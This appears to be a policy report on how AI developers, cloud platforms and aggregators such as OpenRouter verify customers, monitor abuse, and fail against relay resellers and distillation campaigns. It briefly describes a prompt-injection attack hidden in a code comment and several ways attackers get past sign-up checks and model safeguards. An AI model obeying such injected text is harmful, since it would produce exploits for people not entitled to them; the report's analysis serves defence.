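Suppose a thief steals a logistics company's cloud credentials and uses Claude Fable to write software for breaking into networks. A filter flags one of the requests.

On Bedrock, AWS has up to 30 days of the company's Fable traffic, and one of its employees may read the flagged request. AWS can then email the address on the account to ask about the activity. The company learns about the theft if it checks that address. If it doesn't reply, AWS may suspend its access to Fable or to all of Bedrock. The company's contract requires it to tell Anthropic that its account has been compromised, and allows Anthropic to suspend it. But AWS doesn't say that it would tell Anthropic about the flag, and neither AWS nor Anthropic describes how Anthropic would ask AWS to cut off an ordinary customer.

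On Google Cloud, both Google and Anthropic could notice the request. Google's staff may read it, contact the customer and suspend its access to the Agent Platform or to all of Google Cloud. Anthropic also receives the text and can have its own reviewers read it. Google and Anthropic don't say which of them acts first, or whether one must tell the other when it finds a problem, so each might assume the other is dealing with it.

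On Foundry, Anthropic's systems flag the request and its reviewers can read it. Because Anthropic runs the model, it should be able to stop answering without Microsoft's help. Only Microsoft can lock the thief out of the Azure account, which may also contain the customer's databases and backups. A warning from Anthropic would therefore be valuable, and the two companies' request numbers would help Microsoft find the right account. However, neither company describes a procedure for sending such a warning.

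If the thief uses an OpenAI model on Azure instead, Microsoft handles everything from the first alert to the suspension. Microsoft doesn't say whether it tells OpenAI.

| Route, late 2026 | Who may read flagged text | Who can cut off access | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS staff | AWS; Anthropic has a contractual right | No prompts or answers |
| OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock | Nobody; automated analysis only | AWS | No prompts or answers |
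| Claude Fable on Google's Agent Platform | Google and Anthropic staff | Google; Anthropic's powers depend on its terms | Prompts and answers, once the customer turns on sharing |
| Claude Fable on Foundry | Anthropic staff | Anthropic, as operator; Microsoft, through the Azure account | Prompts and answers |
| OpenAI models on Foundry | Microsoft staff, unless the customer is exempt | Microsoft | No prompts or answers |

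If AWS suspends the logistics company's account, the thief could also move to another cloud, such as Google Cloud, with credentials stolen from someone else. Anthropic would receive the new requests there but would have seen nothing of the first attack. AWS could help by describing the attacker's methods without revealing the victim's name or prompts. In April it said it might share anonymised filter statistics with developers, but its November rules no longer mention even that.

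## What do aggregators and products built on a model have to check?

An aggregator such as OpenRouter asks a new customer for very little, and the general terms for building a product on Claude don't require a company to check its users' identities. Model developers mostly pass their rules down through contracts that make each company responsible for the customers it serves. Cybersecurity is the main exception. An organisation in one of Anthropic's cyber tiers needs a second approval before using the tier to serve clients, and it can't yet offer them a product that lets them prompt the model themselves.

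### Opening an account with OpenRouter

OpenRouter (2026) said in August that it processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies. It also announced that it was joining Stripe, a payments company, and that its product would stay the same. *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round* (Capelouto, 2026) describes the start-up TrustedRouter as one of a growing number of similar firms.

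In September, OpenRouter let new users sign up with a Google account, a GitHub account or MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service*, dated 31 August, users must be at least 18 and may have to give an email address or other contact details. They then buy between $5 and $25,000 of credits at a time. According to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from November, they can pay by credit card, Alipay or USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. None of these steps requires a company name, an owner or an intended use, and together they collect less information than Bedrock's short form for Claude.

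If the customer pays by card, a bank has probably identified them. Someone who signs up with a crypto wallet and pays in USDC from their own wallet may never give OpenRouter a name. OpenRouter also accepts Alipay, which belongs to Ant, one of the Chinese groups that Anthropic excludes. This is probably because OpenRouter sells not only Claude but also models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which have no reason to turn Chinese customers away.

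Larger customers sign an order form and commit to a minimum yearly spend under OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (June 2026), so OpenRouter has at least their company names.

### What the developer sees

When a customer uses credits, a developer's checks apply to OpenRouter's account, not the customer. The customer can therefore avoid the stronger checks that developers run on some direct customers. If OpenRouter accepted credits for a model that OpenAI sells directly only to verified customers, someone with only a wallet could use it.

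OpenRouter has a way for developers to tell its customers apart. When a developer requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hashed one, according to its *User Tracking*. Hashing turns an identifier into a string of characters that is very hard to reverse, and the same identifier always gives the same string. Anthropic could therefore notice that 200,000 similar requests in a week carried the same string, but it would have to ask OpenRouter who sent them.

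By default, every request from an OpenRouter account carries the same identity. That works for an individual but not for an app with thousands of users. In September, OpenRouter counted more than 250,000 apps on its service, with 4.2 million users between them. An app can add its own identifier for each user, which OpenRouter mixes into the hash. This is optional, but without separate identifiers, a model developer that blocks one abusive user may block the whole app.

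OpenAI asks something similar of companies that build directly on its API. Its *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises them to hash each user's name or email address, or to send a session number for visitors who haven't logged in.

These identifiers are only as reliable as the app that supplies them. A company that wanted to distil Claude could write its own app and invent a new identifier every few requests, so that one very heavy user looked like thousands of light ones. OpenRouter would be better placed to notice, because all the requests would draw on the same credits. But by default it doesn't store prompts or answers. It ordinarily records only the time, the model and the number of tokens, so it could see the volume of requests but not their content. It can also scan prompts automatically for malware and child sexual abuse material, though under its terms it has no obligation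 to control what users submit.

OpenRouter provides an API that developers can use to report accounts for misuse, and its terms allow it to suspend a customer at a developer's request. Bedrock has no comparable published procedure. OpenRouter doesn't allow suspended users to return, but they can easily get another email address or wallet.

### Passing on region and ownership rules

OpenRouter's customers promise not to use a model from a region, or on behalf of an organisation, that the model's developer excludes. They also promise not to hide their location with a virtual private network. OpenRouter leaves each customer to read the terms for every model, decide whether the customer is eligible to use it, and hold its own customers to the same terms.

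For location, developers have more than this promise to rely on. OpenRouter tries to tell the developer which country each request comes from, though it warns that this may be wrong, and the developer can then refuse the request. OpenRouter's *Provider Integration* explains that such refusals don't count against a developer's uptime score. This is sensible, because OpenRouter sends less traffic to services with low scores, so counting refusals would penalise developers for enforcing their own policies.

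However, OpenRouter normally retries a failed request with the next company that serves the same model. If it also does this after a geographic refusal, a user Anthropic turned away could still get an answer from Claude on Bedrock or Google Cloud, unless those services apply the same rule.

Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers, takes the simpler approach of hiding models that are restricted in a user's region, according to its *Regions and model availability*. It works out the region from the user's IP address, according to a reply in *Why am I being informed that the model is unavailable*, a thread on its support forum. A programmer in Japan can therefore lose access to Claude if their traffic passes through China. The same method would presumably let a programmer in Shanghai use Claude if their traffic passed through Japan.

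An IP address doesn't show who owns a company. OpenRouter can ask a customer for information or certificates that support its eligibility, and can suspend a customer that doesn't supply them, but someone has to become suspicious first. The published sign-up steps don't require a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary to name its parent, and OpenRouter would correctly label the subsidiary's requests as coming from Singapore.

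### What changes when the customer brings a key

When customers bring their own key, the checks on their own developer or cloud account apply again. Zencoder, another coding tool, states in its GPT-5 instructions that a user who adds an OpenAI key can use the model only if their own OpenAI organisation has the required access or has completed verification. Cursor warns that a developer may block a user's region even when the user supplies the key. The developer can also suspend a customer who brings their own key without affecting the aggregator's other users.

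OpenRouter has required customers to bring their own keys for some models, but not always as a safeguard. In September 2026, it offered Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock only to customers with their own Bedrock credentials, "while we work on enabling public access". The restriction applied only to Bedrock and seems to have been temporary.

Syncfusion's *How to Resolve Error (Status Code 403) for O3 Model* (2026), a software company's help page from March, describes a stricter rule for o3, an older OpenAI model. OpenRouter customers needed a key from an OpenAI account in the third usage tier, which generally meant having paid OpenAI at least $100 and waited a week after the first payment. The page is weak evidence of what OpenRouter required for o3, and even weaker evidence of what it requires for current models. Even if the page is accurate, the rule relied on payment history, which doesn't establish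 a customer's identity.

Cost would not be a serious obstacle if a developer wanted aggregators to require customers to use their own keys for its riskiest models. As of November, OpenRouter charged pay-as-you-go customers no fee on the first $25,000 of requests they sent each month with their own keys, and 5% on anything above that.

But the developer has checked only the account holder, who may not be the person using the model. OpenRouter lets everyone in a company's workspace use the company's key unless the company restricts it to certain members. The enterprise agreement also lets a company use its key to serve its end customers, whom the developer hasn't checked. If the company leaves the default fallback on, some of its requests may go through OpenRouter's account instead.

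### When a product becomes resale

Most people who use a frontier model do so through a product that another company has built on it, and have no key themselves. The version of Anthropic's Bedrock terms that AWS had posted in June 2026 allows customers to build such products, as do Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* for direct customers. OpenAI's *Business Terms* give a similar permission.

The Bedrock terms make the company that builds a product responsible for its users. Anthropic can suspend the company's access if a user breaks Anthropic's usage or regional rules, and the company's duty to defend Anthropic against third-party claims also covers users' misuse. The usual limit on the company's liability, the fees it paid over the previous 12 months, doesn't apply.

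That gives the company a financial reason to know its users but doesn't specify how to check them. An established business would take the risk seriously, but a shell company with no assets has little to lose.

The same terms ban unapproved resale but don't define it. A hotel-booking assistant built on Claude is clearly a product, and a service that forwards any prompt its customers send is clearly resale, but a chat app that adds its own name and a few features is harder to classify. OpenRouter's enterprise agreement is similarly unclear. It allows customers to make the service available to their own customers but forbids them to "rent, resell or otherwise allow any third-party access". The most sensible reading is that OpenRouter's customers can build the service into a product but can't sell access to it on its own.

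OpenRouter's ordinary terms also forbid reselling API access, so its customers can't become aggregators themselves. OpenAI's October rule requires the company's approval for any service that gives users direct access to its models, but relay operators ignore such rules.

Google's position is less certain. A developer planning a service called Gate Forge wanted to offer Gemini through either the user's own key or Gate Forge's key with a prepaid balance. In *Confirming resale/reseller policy scope for the Gemini API*, a post on Google's developer forum, the developer reported finding a restriction on reselling certain search results but no general restriction on resale, and asked Google to confirm this. A builder can therefore read the terms carefully and still not know whether the product is allowed.

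### Using a cyber tier to serve clients

Anthropic's cyber programme has a stricter rule for serving clients. By default, Anthropic lets an approved organisation use its tier only internally, on its own code, products and infrastructure. Independent research for bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, also counts as internal use. To do security work for clients, the organisation must first get a tier for itself and then apply again for each service or product. Anthropic can remove organisations from the programme if they serve clients without this approval.

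Anthropic distinguishes three ways of serving a client:

| Type | What the client can do | October 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the company's staff produced with Claude and reviewed | Open | Open |
| Constrained product | Use software built on Claude, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Closed | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
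| Unconstrained product | Prompt the model or see its answers as written | Closed | Closed |

In August, Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that its general aim is to reach as many defenders as it safely can without giving attackers the model's offensive abilities. In October, it listed among its reasons for caution the chance that someone might pass on or repurpose these abilities. Anthropic doesn't justify each category separately, but the order makes sense because it has checked the company and not the company's clients.

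In a managed service, an approved person decides what to ask Claude and reads the result. If a client wants to break into someone else's server, the approved person can refuse. A constrained product has no such person. Instead, the company writes the instructions in advance, so a client can submit code for inspection but can't ask for ransomware. In an unconstrained product, clients could request anything the tier allows, so they would in effect have the tier's access without passing Anthropic's checks.

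A company applying to offer a managed service describes how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. For a constrained product, the company describes what the product does, who uses it and how they interact with it. In both cases, the company names a security contact and an officer who signs off on the application, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The published requirements don't include a list of clients. In October, Anthropic limited managed services to code and systems that the client owns or operates, which leaves the company to check this.

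Anthropic also wants more monitoring when a company has clients. An organisation exempt from data retention can use the exemption only for internal work, and a constrained product must have retention turned on. This seems to rule out Bedrock for such products, since only exempt organisations could use the tiers there in December.

### Enrolment links

Many programmers use Claude inside a coding tool made by another company. If the tool's maker got a cyber tier and let its customers prompt Claude freely, the tool would be an unconstrained product, which Anthropic doesn't accept. With an enrolment link, Anthropic can check the customer instead.

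The customer asks the tool's maker for a link, opens it and signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal. They confirm that they want to connect their account with the tool, then apply to the programme. If Anthropic approves them, they return to the portal and turn on their tier for that tool. This resembles linking a cloud account, except that the customer doesn't run a command to prove they control the account. Instead, Anthropic appears to rely on the tool's maker to give the link to the right customer. In October it said the links expire quickly, so there is less time for someone else to use one.

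The links work only on platforms that support the programme, and Anthropic doesn't say which platforms do. The links cover Defense Access and Red Team Access but not Specialized Access. Anthropic doesn't explain the limit, but one likely reason is that with a coding tool involved, one more company would handle the details of the most sensitive tests.

An enrolment link shares the main advantage of bring your own key, which is that the developer knows which organisation is using the model. The customer needs an Anthropic account but can keep paying the tool's maker. An aggregator could offer the same arrangement if Anthropic agreed to support it.

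### OpenAI's rules for approved customers

OpenAI has no comparable set of categories. Under the addendum to Trusted Access for Cyber, a customer can give access only to its own personnel and needs OpenAI's express written consent to share or sell access to the models' capabilities.

A penetration testing firm could probably still work for clients under these terms. Its own staff would run the model, the client would receive only a report, and the addendum permits authorised security testing without limiting it to the firm's own systems. An automated product is more doubtful, since its buyers are arguably paying for access to the model's capabilities. The product's seller could ask for consent, but the addendum gives no criteria for granting it. Anthropic's categories are easier to design a product around, but OpenAI could approve an unusual product that those categories would exclude.

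OpenAI's government version is much stricter. It bars resale, proxying (forwarding other people's requests), embedding the models in a product and any customer-facing traffic. It also bars use for general corporate security. Contractors and cybersecurity vendors may use it only to support government work OpenAI has approved, and these provisions include no exception for uses that get consent.

### A code scanner for small firms

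Suppose a company with four employees sells a code scanner to online shops. A shop connects its code to the scanner, which checks it every week and returns a list of security flaws.

The simplest version of the scanner doesn't need a cyber tier. Anthropic allows its generally available models to review code and patch known issues, so the company can build the scanner on one of them and doesn't have to verify the shops.

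The shops then complain about false alarms, and the company wants Claude to check whether each flaw is real. An ordinary model may block this work, so the company applies for Defense Access. It verifies its business, attests that its staff use multi-factor authentication, and agrees to replace its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in and stop allowing long-lived keys in this tier. Once the company has Defense Access, it must apply again for the scanner itself.

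Anthropic's answer will depend on what the shops can see and do. If the scanner fills in a fixed list with the file, line, type and severity of each flaw, it fits the description of a constrained product. If the company adds a box where shops can ask Claude about a flaw, the scanner becomes an unconstrained product, which the company can't offer. Showing shops Claude's own explanation of a flaw would cause the same problem, because they would be reading raw output.

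Suggested fixes are harder to classify, and they are what a shop without a programmer needs most. A managed service can deliver patched code because its staff have reviewed it. An automatic scanner would give the shop the fix exactly as Claude wrote it. Anthropic's definitions don't make clear whether that counts as raw output, so the company would have to ask Anthropic.

The company could avoid the question by running the scanner as a managed service, with its staff reviewing every report. With 400 shops and ten minutes per report, that would take about 67 hours a week, or nearly half the working time of its four employees, and would probably make the service too expensive for most of the shops. The company would have to work this way if it also wanted Claude to write working exploits. That needs Red Team Access, and Anthropic accepts constrained products only for Defense Access. To get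 Red Team Access as a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, the company would also need at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

The rule against raw output also protects against prompt injection. For example, a client could hide a sentence in a code comment that tells Claude to ignore its instructions and write an exploit. Even if Claude obeyed, the client wouldn't receive the exploit, because the product returns only a fixed list of files and line numbers.

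However, the categories don't deal with stolen code. A thief who has copied a logistics company's software could sign up as a small shop, submit the code and receive a list of confirmed flaws. The thief would never prompt Claude or see its raw output, so the scanner would still meet Anthropic's definition of a constrained product. Only the scanner company could stop this, by checking that the client controls the code. It could ask each shop to add a line to the settings of the website where the software runs, which the thief couldn't do. This check would work for shop websites but not for software that runs only inside a company's own network.

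Anthropic would have the retained data, but all the scans would come from the scanner company's account. If the company attached a hashed identifier for each shop, Anthropic could single out the suspicious shop without learning the names of the others. Anthropic doesn't ask for one in its published application requirements.

Anthropic can't easily check the shops itself either. Each shop could apply for Defense Access through an enrolment link, but Anthropic intends that tier mainly for people who regularly do security work, and a shop that pays for a scanner probably doesn't employ any.

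## What does unauthorised resale show about the existing checks?

Relays, which resell access to a model without permission, get accounts from developers as well as from cloud platforms. Nobody has published how their traffic divides between the two. But developers' own sign-up checks have clearly failed to keep relays out on a large scale, so making every Bedrock or Azure customer open an account with the developer wouldn't stop unauthorised resale.

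### How relays undercut the official price

A relay works much like OpenRouter with credits, but it spreads its customers' requests across many accounts and usually sends them from a server outside China.

Relays charge far less than the developers. The researcher Zilan Qian reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Claude sold in China for as little as 10% of the usual price, according to deeplearning.ai's *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Kirk's (2026) study for the identity company Okta, *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found discounts of 70% to 90%. An advertisement quoted in China Newsweek's (2026) *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* offered Claude at 7% of the official price.

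Matt Lenhard investigated where this cheap supply comes from, relying mainly on one Chinese-language forum thread. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, relays exploit free trials, other companies' unprotected chatbots, and stolen or disputed card payments. Lenhard also found price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes for relays, according to passages quoted by skybrian.

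These prices suggest that the checks cost relays very little to pass, since customers in China can't buy Claude officially and might be expected to pay more than the official price. But weak checks don't explain the whole discount, because relays have other ways to make money. Some sell their customers' conversations as training data, and some charge for a strong model while supplying a weaker one. When the German research centre CISPA tested a model sold as Gemini 2.5, it scored 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with about 84% for Gemini 2.5 through Google's own API.

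### Counting the relays

Two counts of relay servers by Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, appeared in September 2026. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI*, reports that the researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later raised the total to more than 80,000. The increase may largely reflect a longer search, so it isn't evidence that the market grew eightfold.

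The relays in the first count were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so a single host could do little by shutting them out. In one cluster of 304 of these relays, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes over eight days in late August.

Team Cymru saw only 17 relays send traffic directly to Anthropic's API. The others may have used clouds, other developers' models, or intermediate servers that hid the destination. The 17 uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru considered this consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the prompts or confirm distillation. Coding tools can produce a similar pattern because they often resend a long conversation and files to get a short answer.

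One business can run many servers, so neither count gives the number of resellers. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, from October, cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. The ZDNet Korea column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓* (안, 2026) reports that The Information estimated China had thousands to tens of thousands of resellers.

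Payment records give some idea of demand. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that 40 of the 100 relays it surveyed accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal in the days after American developers released new models, though Chainalysis couldn't confirm the cause.

### The distillation accusations

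Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, the company told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

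By September, Anthropic attributed far more traffic to Alibaba than it had in June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports more than 151 million exchanges from May to July. That total overlaps with the June figure, so the two can't be added. If the June figure was complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. In either case, Anthropic's bans hadn't kept Alibaba out. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second.

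The September report also gives enough detail to estimate how hard several companies used each account:

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

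A limit on requests per account might have caught Alibaba but not Moonshot, whose average account sent fewer requests than many ordinary programmers do. Moonshot's requests were also harder to recognise because real people had written them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded questions from users of its own Kimi model to Claude, showed those users Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

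Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't examine the records behind its findings. But OpenAI also told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, according to Just Security. In September, three American agencies said in a joint advisory that distillation was the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, CyberScoop reported. China's commerce ministry replied that companies everywhere use distillation, including American ones.

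### Direct accounts or clouds?

Anthropic said in February that relay networks spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' clouds, but it didn't say how much went through each, and its September report doesn't either. According to thenote.app's summary of the advisory, the American agencies listed APIs, cloud providers and aggregators as routes. The summary doesn't give the share of traffic for each route.

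There is strong evidence that the checks on direct sign-up fail. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which appear to be its own programmes. It said these were the pathways most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. About 87% of the relays in Team Cymru's first count also ran software that can turn a subscription into API access. Anthropic sells its Pro and Max subscriptions directly to individuals, so a relay that pools them doesn't need a cloud account. However, the software alone doesn't show which accounts a relay uses.

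The sign-up checks on cloud platforms fail too. Kirk describes a service called Poison Claude that ran on $100 bonus credits from AWS and had nearly 900 active users. Another reseller claimed to use start-up credits, which can reach $350,000 at Google. The Financial Times reported in July that Chinese groups also accessed Claude on Azure through foreign subsidiaries.

The resale of free credits suggests that some accounts cost very little to open. According to 안, relays collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives new customers. At a tenth of the official price, that credit sells for 50 cents, so a relay profits from it only if opening the account costs less than that. A $100 AWS credit would sell for $10 at the same discount. Neither 50 cents nor $10 would pay for much forged paperwork, though a relay that also sells conversations could spend somewhat more.

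Anthropic's figures probably undercount unauthorised use on cloud platforms. Anthropic describes the wording of Alibaba's prompts, which it could read on services it operates but not on Bedrock. Its totals could miss a similar campaign on Bedrock unless AWS noticed it and told Anthropic.

A breakdown of relay traffic by route would show which checks work better. The clouds bring in almost half of Anthropic's revenue, so if they carried, say, only a tenth of the relay traffic, their checks would probably be stronger than Anthropic's. Anthropic, AWS, Google and Microsoft could each count the fraudulent accounts they find on their own services. Until they publish such figures, the evidence doesn't support treating resale platforms as the main weak point.

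### What each check would have stopped

Location checks based on internet addresses stop people who connect directly from China but do little against relays, whose main service is to supply an address in another country.

Payment checks can catch a stolen card once its owner reports it, but Anthropic says Alibaba's first pool of accounts used virtual cards. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* also describes middlemen who accept cryptocurrency without checking identity and then fund a genuine account, which leaves the developer with no useful name to pursue.

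Requiring a government document and a live selfie would stop most accounts opened under invented names. In one month, Kirk's team logged more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for an AI video service from 251 internet addresses, and software can't easily produce a living person for each attempt. But Uren reports that brokers forge documents and, if that fails, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for the check. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person makes recruiting people more expensive.

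Anthropic accuses MiniMax of running a relay through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax, apparently to collect customers' exchanges with American models. An ownership check in a business register might have revealed the connection, but none of the published checks for direct or cloud customers requires the owners' names.

Statements of purpose are almost useless against unauthorised resale. Anthropic found one account, created with a random email address, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Even if the account holder had filled in a form honestly, it could have described only its resale business, not what each customer wanted to do.

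Other relays steal and use accounts that have passed every check. Kirk examined data released in August that had been stolen from 5,871 infected computers, and found thousands of valid login sessions for technology and AI services. Anthropic described a separate case in which criminals used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Spending caps and lists of approved internet addresses would limit this damage.

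Okta hasn't seen passkeys, which tie a login to a person's device, in any of the fake sign-up campaigns it tracks. That is encouraging, but Okta sells login security, and fraudsters may be choosing services that don't require passkeys.

Some buyers get a model's outputs without having an account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Only the developer or platform that supplied Claude to the intermediary that recorded the conversations could have prevented this, and no check on SenseTime would have helped.

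Monitoring found the campaigns that the other checks missed, though often after millions of exchanges. Anthropic now requires proof of identity when monitoring shows signs of resale or use from an excluded country. This limits an expensive check to the cases where it is most likely to be useful, and most honest customers don't have to go through it.

### China's action against relays

China has its own reasons to act. On 8 June, the Ministry of State Security warned developers about relays that leak private data, sell conversations or install backdoors on users' computers. Jiang (2026) reported the warning in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, and China Newsweek described it in more detail. The ministry was concerned about the safety of Chinese users, not American companies' sales rules.

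In May, the owner of a Shanghai relay announced its closure and said police had held them for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models. Other operators then shut down, one operator told China Newsweek. That operator's supplier had also begun to require resellers to hold an internet business registration, which needs a legally established company and, for a provincial service, at least 1 million yuan in capital. On paper, this is a stricter check than Bedrock's form for Claude.

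It hasn't ended the market. Team Cymru and The Information both found it thriving months later, and another operator told China Newsweek that opening a relay cost only 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, or a few hundred dollars. In September, China's internet regulator turned to the AI developers. It questioned the seven companies Anthropic had accused, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to 안, who works with one of the seven, MiniMax, on its Korean business. The regulator may have acted because the two companies had sent Chinese users' data, including police records, to an American company.

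### Do stricter checks only move the traffic?

Uren argues that anything short of an outright ban will have little effect. AI companies, students, programmers and professors all pay for relays, and different businesses supply the phone numbers, identities, payments and servers. If a developer blocks one supplier, another can take its place. ASIS International reports that a House committee found Chinese users kept their access through relays and resellers even after American developers tightened their controls. According to deeplearning.ai, restrictions can also fail to stop determined users while harming honest ones.

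Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic and argue that Washington already has the tools to pursue resellers. Developers can also make access more expensive without eliminating it. Suppose a broker charges $50 for a person who will pass a live identity check. A relay that earns 50 cents from each free credit would have to stop reselling them, but Alibaba could replace 5,000 banned accounts for $250,000, a small sum for a company its size.

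Anthropic's stronger safeguards have had mixed results. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6, a less capable Claude model, and another American developer's model because they considered the protections weaker. Anthropic also said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't open to the public. Customer checks may be part of the reason, but intruders are also much easier to notice among a small number of approved customers.

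Reducing the volume of distillation helps only if the reduction is large. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected. Halving Alibaba's 151 million exchanges might therefore make little difference.

Volume matters even less for other misuse. A criminal who wants help breaking into one company needs only one working account, and a $50 identity check would hardly be an obstacle. Higher costs can put relays that depend on thousands of free accounts out of business, but they can't stop this criminal from using a model that is open to everyone.

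## What does the law require of developers and platforms?

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires anyone to verify the identity of a customer who buys ordinary access to a finished AI model. The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require it either, nor does the European Union's AI Act. Developers, platforms and aggregators can each decide how much to ask customers, and the forms and identity checks they use come from contracts and company policy.

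American sanctions come closest to a legal requirement to verify customers. They forbid US companies to deal with listed people and organisations, with companies at least half owned by those parties, and with most customers in a few countries such as North Korea. Access to a model counts as a service, so the sanctions bind OpenRouter as much as Amazon. A company can be liable even if it didn't know who its customer was, so it has good reason to check customers' names against the list. But the sanctions don't require it to ask for a passport or the names of owners, and they don't cover Chinese companies in general.

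Most proposals to go further concern rented computing power, meaning the use of chips in a data centre. A customer who rents chips chooses what software to run on them and so can train its own model, whereas a customer who buys access to a finished model only sends text to software that someone else runs. A law written for chip rental may therefore not apply to a customer who buys access to Claude, even if the same cloud company sells both.

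### Checks on people who rent chips

Much of the debate began with *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which proposed that the US government require cloud companies that supply very large amounts of computing power to check their customers. Egan and Heim credited Microsoft and other researchers with suggesting the idea earlier.

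The US can't recall a chip once an exporter has shipped it, but a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and cut that customer off at any time. Egan and Heim therefore preferred checks to a complete ban on Chinese access to American clouds. They feared a ban would cost US companies business and push China to build its own supply.

The scheme would work like this:

1. The government sets a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer can buy without a check. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2.
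2. The cloud company estimates each customer's total from the hours of chip use it already bills, without looking at the customer's data.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the company identifies it and its owners, compares the details with government registers and asks what the computing is for.
4. The company reports customers that match a high-risk profile, for example because their funding is unclear or they have strong links to a country of concern.

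The ownership check is stricter than any check that developers or clouds publish for ordinary model customers. It covers everyone who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. Egan and Heim also wanted cloud companies to investigate customers who sublet their computing power, and to share information so that nobody could split one large project among several clouds. They warned that American antitrust law might restrict this sharing.

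The scheme excludes access to finished models, and its threshold would do little against distillation. If a model needed 400 billion calculations for each token, and the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged 10,000 tokens, the campaign would have used about 6 × 10²³ calculations. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so Alibaba would have reached only 3% of the threshold. Competitors copy a model's abilities because doing so takes much less computing than developing them.

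### The Commerce Department's unfinished rule

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. Unlike Egan and Heim's customer checks, these would have applied only to foreign customers and had no computing threshold, so they would have covered small accounts as well as large ones. Providers would also have needed some way to tell which customers were foreign, so American customers would probably have had to answer questions too.

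Violating the proposed rule could have led to civil or criminal penalties, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* (2024). Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could also have granted exemptions, or imposed prohibitions and conditions on customers from certain countries. "IaaS" stands for infrastructure as a service, which means rented computing power.

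The proposal's definition of that term probably excluded services that give access only to a finished model, such as Claude. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal covered processing, storage, networks and other basic computing resources on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined". Claude is predefined software, since a customer can send it prompts but can't replace it with another program.

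An AWS account, however, gives a customer access to both ordinary servers and Bedrock. If AWS had been required to check foreign customers before opening their accounts, it would incidentally have checked most foreign customers of Claude on Bedrock. The proposal would have made the platforms' checks stricter, but it probably would not have covered Anthropic's direct sales or OpenRouter's credits, because these companies sell answers from models rather than the use of servers.

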